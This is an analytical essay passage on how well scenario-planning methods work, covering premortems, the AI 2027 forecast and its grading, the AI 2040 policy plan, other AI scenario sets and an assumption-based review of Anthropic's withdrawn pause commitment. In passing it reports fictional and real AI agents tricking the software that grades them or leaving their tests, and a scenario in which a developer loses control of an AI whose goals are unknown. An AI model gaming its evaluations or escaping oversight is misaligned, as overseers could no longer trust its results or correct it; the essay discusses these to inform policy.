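This is the largest randomised test of anything called scenario training, and it used real events, so the researchers could check the answers. But the course also warned against the mistakes that Tetlock had found, and nobody knows how much of the benefit came from those warnings. Forecasters had to estimate, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The tournament supplied these questions, whereas in a company with a blind spot nobody has asked the right one.

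The two kinds of training could work well together. A planning team could use scenarios to list possible events, then have people trained in probability estimate how likely each one is from past cases and check that the estimates add up to 100 per cent. This would avoid the error in the Canada exercise and still let the team search for new possibilities.

In the last week, working in a team made a bigger difference than either kind of training. Team members could share news and question one another's reasoning. Scenario workshops also involve discussion, so part of their effect may come from that rather than from the scenarios. A good experiment would therefore give the control group as much time to discuss the plan.

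### The premortem

A premortem also begins with an imagined future, but it takes less than an hour and covers one plan. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for teams that are about to carry out a plan. The leader tells the team to suppose that the plan has failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are listed, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

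At the boiler company, the leader might say that it is now year six and half the factory is idle. Everybody has to give a reason why, so the young sales representative can mention the fitters as safely as Unum's staff could argue from their cards. Writing the reasons in private also prevents the first senior person to speak from setting the direction.

In *Back to the future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington studied how people explain events. They varied whether an event lay in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or only possible. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete incidents, when they treated the event as certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself. This supports the leader's instruction to treat the failure as a fact. Klein wrote in 2007 that the experiment had found that imagining an event has already happened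 improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. But the experiment did not test whether the explanations were correct, and a longer list of reasons can also contain more wrong ones.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. Participants read a plan for dealing with an influenza epidemic and rated their confidence in it. Some then did a premortem, while others used other methods, such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. Confidence fell most in the premortem group. Lower confidence, like a wider range, is an improvement only if people had been too confident before. A technique that made people doubt good and bad plans equally would have produced the same result.

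The case for the premortem therefore rests mostly on how little time it takes and how sensibly it deals with hierarchy. That may be enough to justify spending forty minutes on one, but a long list of reasons for failure does not prove that the team has found the important ones.

### Whether the exercises uncover hidden assumptions

None of these experiments measured how many hidden assumptions people found, although finding them is the main reason for testing a plan with scenarios. A few researchers have studied the related question of how wide a range of possibilities participants imagine.

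Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, simulated part of an intuitive logics workshop. Participants gave extreme values to the forces that might shape the future. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" ones and others for "surprising" ones. "Probable" and "plausible" produced much the same values, while "surprising" produced more extreme ones. Scenario planners normally ask for plausible futures to get people to look beyond the probable ones, and this experiment suggests that the instruction may not work. Asking for surprising values instead is easy, but a more extreme value for a force already on the list doesn't add a new force to it. Managers could lower their worst case for boiler sales to 30,000 and still not think of the fitters.

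Scenarios also depend on what participants read beforehand. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, in which real but one-sided views of the business environment could dramatically change the scenarios participants wrote. The person who prepares the briefing can therefore unintentionally pass on a blind spot to the whole workshop. Wright and Goodwin describe a similar danger when participants use only their own beliefs, since turning a belief into a convincing story strengthens it. They cite an observation that participants keep choosing familiar economic factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates, as their main uncertainties.

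Researchers could test directly whether scenarios help teams find blind spots. They could collect old plans that failed because of an assumption nobody had written down, remove the names, and give them to teams that do not know what happened. Some teams would write scenarios, others would do a premortem, and others would discuss the plan for the same length of time. The researchers would count how many teams found the assumption that caused the failure and how many harmless assumptions each team listed. Both counts matter because a team that questions everything will include the right answer in a list too long to use. The water agency's analysts needed both coverage and density for the same reason.

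### From changed judgement to better results

Some researchers doubt that experiments can settle whether scenarios improve judgement. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg objected in the 1970s that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Scenario work at Shell lasted years and involved people with power and careers at stake, conditions that a short experiment with students cannot reproduce. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test treatments separately even when they expect them to work best in combination. Researchers can likewise test single steps of a scenario exercise, repeat the tests in different settings and use case studies to learn how the steps work together.

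So far they have mostly tested steps that are a long way from results.

| Experiment | Participants | Main measure | Was there a right answer to check against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | Business students | Width of ranges | Not from the width alone |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 people | Confidence and uncertainty | No, the forecasts ran for fifty years |
| Meissner and Wulf | 252 management students | Framing bias and self-rated decisions | For framing only |
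| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Recommendations and confidence | No, the investments were for thirty years |
| Healey and Hodgkinson | Players of a business game | Switching to a new strategy | Yes, within the game |
| Tetlock | Political and economic experts | Probabilities | Yes |
| Mellers and colleagues | Volunteers, all with degrees | Brier scores | Yes |
| Veinott and colleagues | Readers of an epidemic plan | Confidence in the plan | No |

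In experiments with a right answer, scenarios helped people abandon a failing strategy in a game and scenario training slightly improved forecasts, but an exercise with many scenarios made experts' probability estimates worse. The evidence supports the claim that scenarios change what people think about particular options, and it suggests that they make some people more willing to choose a flexible plan. It does not support a general claim that scenarios cure overconfidence.

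Evidence about whole companies is weaker still. Phadnis and colleagues mention a 2001 study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful firms can more easily afford planning departments, so the profits may have led to the scenario planning. The experiments by Phadnis and colleagues also don't show how long a change of mind lasts, because the transport experts gave their final answers before leaving the workshop and nobody asked them again once they were back at work.

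## AI 2027 and tabletop games about advanced AI

The transport experts were advising on the next thirty years, so nobody can yet check whether scenarios improved their advice. *AI 2027* allows a much earlier check. The AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit, published this scenario in April 2025 with numerical predictions of what AI would be able to do by specific dates, and it graded the first of them ten months later.

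AI 2027 runs from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to AI that surpasses people at every task by the end of 2027. It covers one path in great detail instead of several in outline. Readers can ask why each event would follow from the last, but they learn little about how well a plan would work if progress were slow.

### How the authors wrote the story

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with human-level abilities, might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had both worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the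 text to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 draws on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. Its team wrote the first few months, then the next few, and so on to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. After finishing one ending, called "race", they wrote a more hopeful one, called "slowdown", from roughly the same premises.

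Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By the group's own account, that scenario got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted American limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague claims about the future are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working out even when each is unlikely. The dates in the story roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication, 2027 was only the group's most likely year, and their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance and each of the next eight years 10 per cent. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50 per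 cent. The group added a note about this in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", presumably because readers had taken the title as a firm date.

### What the story assumes about the leading developer

AI 2027 calls its leading AI developer OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. It assumes that OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other developers and uses AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by January 2027, three times as fast.

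In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. Together they write code like 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet OpenBrain's research is only 4 times as fast as it would be without AI, because some other parts of research do not speed up as much as programming.

OpenBrain doesn't release its best models. Its security can't stop a determined government, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Its researchers train models to follow a written description of how they should behave, but they can observe only a model's behaviour, not whether it has adopted the goals they intended. People at the company generally assume that its methods work well enough and expect anyone who disagrees to prove it. Wack had done the reverse at Shell by making the managers who expected steady growth explain why it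 would continue.

The crisis comes with Agent-4, which speeds up research 50-fold. OpenBrain's staff can't tell whether Agent-4 shares their goals, and DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but stopping would give up its lead. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes both endings as grim. In one, humanity loses control to its machines, and in the other, a few executives and politicians hold more power than anyone in history.

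### How the forecasts have held up

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the group's forecasts for 2025 with what happened. The quantities the group could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptive predictions were on time.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
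| Annualised revenue of the leading developer | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First developer worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American developer | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65 per cent depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. One comparison also depends on whether it uses the authors' model or the graph in the original report, which they drew wrongly. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete has grown 1.04 times as fast as in the model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph.

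At 65 per cent of the pace, the events set in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in December 2027. By the same calculation, the story would end in the middle of 2029. The group expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it adjusted this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved earlier again. One forecast is for when a developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of data on newly tested models.

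The authors graded themselves, and some of their judgements are hard to check. One reader pointed out that they had put the top developer's lead at up to two months without saying which developer was ahead. The grading also covers the part of the story that was easiest to predict. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend trends, whereas the authors think the events of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. A programming score from 2025 can't be used to test forecasts of events such as the theft of Agent-2 or the crisis over Agent-4.

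The shorter lead matters more to the plot than the slower test scores, because a developer can slow down without falling behind only if it has a lead. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40 per cent of whom worked for leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. Qubit reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, with a third of it given up for safety. This suggests that people in the industry don't expect the leader to wait long, although a show of hands at Kokotajlo's own talk is weak evidence.

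### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed using scenarios to test policies. In scenario scrutiny, a writer describes a concrete, plausible future in which a proposal makes the world better, and notes where the story breaks down. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to explain why.

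| Proposal | Where the story breaks down |
|---|---|
| Develop AGI democratically, with many nations | The proposer may not be able to say what this would involve |
| Retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI | AI can learn the new jobs too |
| Reach AGI before China | Nobody has said what the winner would do before China catches up |
| Make developers legally liable for harm | In the Agent-4 crisis, OpenBrain faces the same choice as before |

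The group accepts that liability could still prevent other kinds of harm, and that a modest proposal need not solve the whole problem. But it thinks supporters of such a proposal should describe a future in which the proposal helps and say how likely that future is. The group considers a plausible story only a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which doesn't entitle the builder to the contract.

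### A pause that nobody could verify

The method exposed a gap in the group's plan. The group wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task as well as the best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply.

If the two presidents sign the agreement, each government would gain by continuing AI development in secret while the other pauses. Each knows that the other faces the same temptation, so even a government that would prefer to keep its word has a reason to break it first. For the scenario to continue, each side must be able to find out what the other is doing in its data centres.

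Those checks would have to be good. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a government gains 6 from a secret project that nobody discovers and loses 3 if the other side discovers it. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating pays unless

3*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3.

The numbers are invented, but with these stakes, inspectors who discover half of all secret projects could not save the agreement.

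The authors realised that much of the technology for such checks did not exist. The governments could not verify the pause if they signed in time, and might sign too late if they waited for the technology. The authors therefore went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". The change also affected which policies they now consider most urgent.

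While their plan was only a general idea, the authors had not noticed that verification was a load-bearing assumption. They found it by asking what would have to come before the result they wanted, much as a planner does in backcasting. The assumption also gives governments a signpost. If nobody is developing verification technology well before the deadline, governments can no longer count on a verified pause.

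### What the method costs

A policymaker can read a list of principles at a glance, but a scenario takes much longer. The format also hides how sure the writer is of each step, because a story follows one path and the writer can't easily add "with 38% probability" to each event. Critics may then spend their time on details that don't affect the conclusion. The writer may also become more confident while still confused about the parts the story skips.

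The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk is anchoring, or giving one scenario too much weight because somebody has written it down. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures, and it wants to write many scenarios with different starting points. Scenarios this detailed are slow to write, and the second large one took most of the group's time for a year. Shorter ones are more practical, and the group says even a single page is better than nothing.

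One reader of the proposal objected to the test of equilibrium because governments don't always follow their interests, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs and changing export controls as examples of policy driven by ego or whim. The group had already allowed for actors who are ignorant or fail to coordinate, if the writer explained why. This only partly answers the objection. Scenarios that leave out whims will miss some real dangers, but a writer who includes them freely can make any plan succeed or fail.

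### The promised policy scenario

When the AI Futures Project proposed scenario scrutiny, it was already writing a scenario about what the American government should do. It published the scenario on 9 July 2026 as *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. They also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Separate supplements now cover verification and secret AI projects.

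Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote a little of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the American government makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally, including by trying to thwart the United States when they have an incentive.

The authors therefore exempted one actor from their own test, the US government, whose cooperation the plan most depends on. They had a reason, since any advice to a government has to assume that the government will take it. They also compare Plan A with four other plans, which represent the main ways the United States could respond or fail to respond. But an official deciding whether to rely on Plan A needs to know what might persuade a president to adopt it and what might make the next president abandon it.

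Critics focused on this point. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. A reader who admired the scenario thought its political assumptions should be explicit. He said it seemed to depend on American leaders seeing AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, when most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. He also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, which he thought would be popular. A government takeover would change who controls the research that Plan A would open, so it deserves its own branch.

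### Forecasts that influence what they predict

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI one day and hopes ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then. He also told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. Shell's planners combined analysis and persuasion in 1973, when they visited governments to warn them about oil.

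A scenario can change events once powerful people read it. If officials read that a rival country is about to race for superintelligence, they may start racing too and help make the scenario come true. If it frightens them into an agreement instead, it turns out to be wrong because they believed it. If 2028 passes without a crisis like the one over Agent-4, nobody will be able to tell from that alone whether the forecast was bad or the warning worked. A fair test requires authors to say in advance what they expect if nobody acts, as *AI 2040* does when it gives 2030 as the date without a deal.

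*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, lists this effect among the limitations of current forecasting methods. It recommends that forecasters estimate how the outlook would change under different policies. An official who hears only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance.

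Language models may also be trained on scenarios like AI 2027. Their training text includes stories about AI deceiving its makers, and some people worry that the models could learn to behave the same way. The AI Futures Project responded to this concern in a 2025 post titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

### Playing the story instead of writing it

Someone writing a scenario alone can easily make one of the actors too helpful. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, each participant plays one actor and follows that actor's goals and incentives. The group values the exercise because it produces stories that are roughly in equilibrium.

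In a tabletop game of the Agent-4 crisis, different people would play the heads of OpenBrain and DeepCent and the American president. An author can have OpenBrain stop to suit the plot, but the person playing its chief executive has to decide while DeepCent's player is waiting for a chance to overtake. The president's player might seize the company, forcing everyone else to reconsider. Afterwards, the group can ask why each player acted as they did and whether a real executive would have had the same reasons.

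The group drew on about 25 of these exercises for *AI 2027* and on further ones for *AI 2040*. Its introduction to *AI 2027* gives the number of exercises but not who played or how often the games ended in disaster or agreement. Those details matter because games among people with similar views are not independent pieces of evidence. The starting point also matters, as it did in Exercise Cygnus. Players who begin with a two-month lead cannot discover how a company might have gained a longer one.

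Kokotajlo brought his experience at OpenAI to this work, and the group talked to experts at the major American developers while writing *AI 2040*. However, *AI 2040* lists those conversations separately from the tabletop exercises, and it names no developer that changed a plan as a result of either. The clearest change it describes is to its own plan, to which the group added the verification programme as a result of writing a scenario rather than playing one.

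A developer's executives could learn more by playing the crisis in their own roles. They would find out who in the company can order a halt, and how long the others would take to agree. They would also need to assign each resulting action to a named person with a deadline, to avoid repeating what happened after Exercise Alice.

### One path or a set

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends testing AI policies against several futures because neither AI experts nor trained forecasters have predicted AI reliably. It starts with what it calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine which policies would work. For example, AGI could arrive in five years, in twenty years or not in the foreseeable future, and making it safe could be easy, moderately hard or very hard, which gives nine futures. Considering timing and difficulty together can change a judgement. If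 safety is easy, an early arrival may do more good, even though a later one may sound better in general.

The number of futures soon becomes unmanageable. One study that Convergence Analysis describes had 14 parameters with 47 possible values in total, which produced 15,116,544 combinations. Its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four, so the result can't be better than the forecasts.

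Convergence Analysis suggests judging a policy within each future by describing possible routes to catastrophe, called threat models, and routes to avoiding it, called theories of victory. *AI 2040* is an unusually detailed theory of victory. Convergence Analysis also thinks a good theory of victory should keep reducing the danger instead of holding it at a low level. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

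The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre's researchers began with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that were relevant to policy and largely independent of one another, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead. Each could be true or false, which gave 512 combinations. The researchers then used morphological analysis to remove combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

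They ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments before AI has tripled the speed of research, which removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. But governments can act on what they expect AI to do. In *AI 2027*, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, when OpenBrain is working only 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. The American government in the scenario holds back at first, but a real one might not.

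The Centre for Future Generations also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought these futures unlikely. This is reasonable for a set of warnings. But because the Centre chose which futures to include, readers cannot use the set to judge how likely trouble is, and the Centre's headline, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, goes too far.

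"Plateau", the scenario with the slowest progress, is the most useful contrast with *AI 2027*. Its 2026 stage can already be compared with events.

| "Plateau" in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Coding agents become routine in software teams | Coding agents took over quickly in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten |
| Money for large data centres becomes hard to find | OpenAI's value had risen from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025, and growth in computing power was mostly on the pace of *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project |
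| Progress levels off as developers run out of good data | Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier in the first quarter, according to the AI Futures Project |
| Talk of an AI arms race with China fades | In July the AI Futures Project still thought such a race dangerous enough to need an international deal |

"Plateau" was right about coding agents and wrong about the slowdown it is named for. That does not discredit the set, because most scenarios in any set will not happen. Its more instructive mistake was to link cheating with slow progress. In "Plateau", agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and this helps to hold progress back. Real agents also exploited their tests in 2026, and some left them altogether, but they became more capable at the same time. A reader of "Plateau" could have taken their cheating as a sign of weak AI.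 Planners who use a scenario should therefore also ask what would happen if only half of it came true.

The set can still test a plan like *AI 2040*. In one ending of "Plateau", a company makes a breakthrough in 2027 and its rivals learn how it was done. One of them releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by December a group has removed its protections. Inspectors in large data centres could not stop criminals who already had a copy, and a rule that made all research public might have spread the breakthrough sooner. A government that adopted Plan A would also need stronger defences against hacking.

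Comparing the two approaches is also of limited use because their authors did not work independently. The Centre's researchers took ideas from Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team, and regularly discussed their work in a network founded by Convergence Analysis. These contacts probably improved the scenarios, but they also make shared blind spots more likely.

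Scenario sets also need regular revision. The Centre stopped updating its content in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows an earlier British set that officials developed in 2023 but published only in 2025. Sarma and colleagues suggest signposts that should make planners who expect slow progress reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

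The Centre for Future Generations considered whether a leading developer would cross a limit in its own safety policy that should force it to pause, but did not keep this among its nine uncertainties. The researchers noted that the company might find a way to continue.

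## Anthropic's commitment to pause, examined by assumption-based planning

Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, promised in a September 2023 safety policy to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise never led to a pause, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026, mainly because it thought less careful competitors would take the lead if it paused alone.

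The promise can be tested as a plan by listing what it depended on and then looking for documents from the time that mention the same weaknesses. This is fairer than relying on hindsight, which makes it easy to say that the promise was bound to fail.

### How assumption-based planning works

In assumption-based planning, analysts take an existing plan and look for assumptions that could ruin it if they turn out to be false. James Dewar and other RAND researchers developed the method while helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been planning by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argues that trends are a poor guide in very uncertain times, such as after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Its main example is a 1990 draft describing how the Army would fight in future.

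The analysts begin by listing the plan's assumptions, and they learn most from statements that reflect a choice. If an army decides to stress attack over defence, for example, the analysts can ask what kind of world would make that the right decision. A promise to train soldiers of the highest quality tells them little, because no army would promise the opposite. The RAND team listed 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit, from the Army's documents and conversations with the people who wrote them.

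Next, the analysts pick out the assumptions that *Assumption-based planning* (Dewar, 2002) calls "load-bearing" and the 1993 report calls "important". The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but it would have operated in the same way without them, so this assumption was not load-bearing. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because much of the plan relied on them.

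To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, the researchers asked 16 experts at RAND to imagine they had been asleep for thirty years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army's role should now be. An expert who asks whether there has been a breakthrough in weapons presumably thinks one is plausible. The researchers then matched the questions to the assumptions and chose four vulnerable assumptions to study in detail, including the one about long-range weapons.

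The analysts then choose signposts for each vulnerable assumption. If another country demonstrated a defence against precision weapons, that would be a fairly clear signpost, and the Army would have some time before it met the defence in battle. Other assumptions are harder to monitor. The Army also assumed it would keep its leading role in global stability, but a single United Nations peacekeeping mission would not show that it had lost that role.

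Finally, the analysts choose shaping and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to protect an assumption, or to make it fail if the organisation would welcome that. For example, the Army could fund research into defeating an enemy's countermeasures. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails. The Army could, for instance, train some units to fight without long-range weapons. Dewar and colleagues recommend choosing hedging actions by writing a short account of a world in which the assumption has already failed.

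No organisation can take every action at once, so the analysts ask whether a warning will come early enough. If a defence takes five years to build and the signpost will appear two years before the assumption fails, work has to start before the signpost appears.

Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is weak evidence.

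### Three scenarios for the difficulty of alignment

Six months before its promise, Anthropic published an essay about its strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The essay contains three scenarios for how hard alignment will be, where alignment means making advanced AI systems behave as their makers intend.

| Scenario | Difficulty of alignment | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help policymakers with the wider effects of AI |
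| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers and spread safe ways of training AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and warn the world not to build such systems |

Anthropic chose a range of research that would be most useful in the intermediate scenario but would also help in the other two, rather than planning for only one. This is close to a robust strategy. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone built very powerful AI, and that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". It concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic world until it had enough evidence otherwise.

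The three scenarios differ only in how hard the technical problem is. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic says that races between companies or nations could lead them to deploy untrustworthy AI, but none of the scenarios depends on whether such a race happens. Combining the three levels of difficulty with whether competitors cooperate would have given six scenarios. In one of them, researchers can make AI safe if they have enough time, but any company that takes the time falls behind. This is close to the situation Anthropic described in 2026.

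In his undated note *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticised the essay for ignoring other developers and the incentives of everyone involved. He asked whether other companies would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work and how Anthropic would deal with governments.

### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic had announced in the essay that it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from any AI developer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

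The policy was a series of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a particular way, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons required ASL-3. These safeguards include stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

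Anthropic left the levels from ASL-4 upwards largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards they would require. RAND's analysts had the same difficulty with an unfinished Army plan, and had to add a step that tried to connect the plan's assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended (Leed, Isaacson and Dewar, 1997). A similar step would have been useful for Anthropic's policy, which described what the company would do but did not explain how a pause would make the world safer.

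A pause until the safeguards are ready suits the intermediate scenario, where researchers can build them given enough time. In the optimistic scenario, the safeguards are likely to be ready, so a pause is seldom necessary. In the pessimistic scenario, they are never ready, so a company that keeps its promise stops permanently. The company would then depend entirely on persuading everyone else to stop too.

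### What the promise depended on

An analyst can ask under what conditions promising to pause would have been the right choice. Anthropic had to be able to tell when a model had become dangerous and finish the safeguards soon enough to avoid a long pause. If a long pause did become necessary, its competitors had to stop too, either voluntarily or because governments made them. Planners could have set the following signposts in 2023.

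| Assumption | Signpost that it is failing | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors will accept similar limits | A competitor passes a threshold without similar safeguards and carries on | OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, but by February 2026 Anthropic thought it likely enough that others would carry on without strong safeguards |
| Governments will act as the danger grows | Models approach a threshold and no government is preparing to limit development | California, New York and the European Union began to require published safety policies, but the US federal government moved slowly |
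| Developers can measure when a model becomes dangerous | Testers still disagree months after a model approaches a threshold | Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution and could not establish in the next nine months whether the risk was high |
| Safeguards will be ready in time | The next safeguards will take longer to build than the next dangerous model | ASL-3 proved feasible, but Anthropic saw no realistic way to meet the higher levels alone |

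The policy also had successes. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that the promise pushed it to build better classifiers and that similar policies influenced the new laws. But these laws mostly require companies to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They do not stop a competitor from developing a dangerous model while Anthropic pauses.

The assumption about competitors mattered only if the safeguards were late. Let *s* be the chance that they are ready in time, and *c* the chance that competitors stop if Anthropic has to pause. Assuming that the safeguards work, the promise succeeds with a probability of

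*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

Suppose *c* is only 20 per cent. If *s* is 90 per cent, the promise still succeeds 92 per cent of the time, and a planner might reasonably not worry about competitors. If *s* falls to 30 per cent, the promise succeeds only 44 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how an assumption can become load-bearing without any change to the plan's text. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in time, so it did not find out whether anyone would have joined it in a pause.

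The higher levels were much harder. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy seemed to require Anthropic to protect its most capable models from theft by governments. He says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to build it by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. By the test of warning time, Anthropic had to decide what to do before it reached the next threshold.

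Planners could have prepared for that decision by imagining a world in which the assumptions had failed. In this world, Anthropic's next model needs protection that nobody has built, and two competitors are a few months behind, with no law requiring them to stop. Williams and Freund saw three options in 2026: Anthropic could pause and fall behind, use an exception in its policy to carry on, or drop the promise and explain why. Managers could have produced much the same list in an afternoon in 2023, which would have given them time to tell their staff and the public which option they preferred.

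### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. But it now only recommends the stronger protection against theft by governments, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standards alone.

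Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but wanted to prepare for it.

Another reason was that danger is hard to measure. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused at this stage would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

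Experiments give his pessimism some support. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites games in which players can pay to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they contribute much less, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers have far more at stake than players in a game, but they face the same problem if nobody can say which model is too dangerous.

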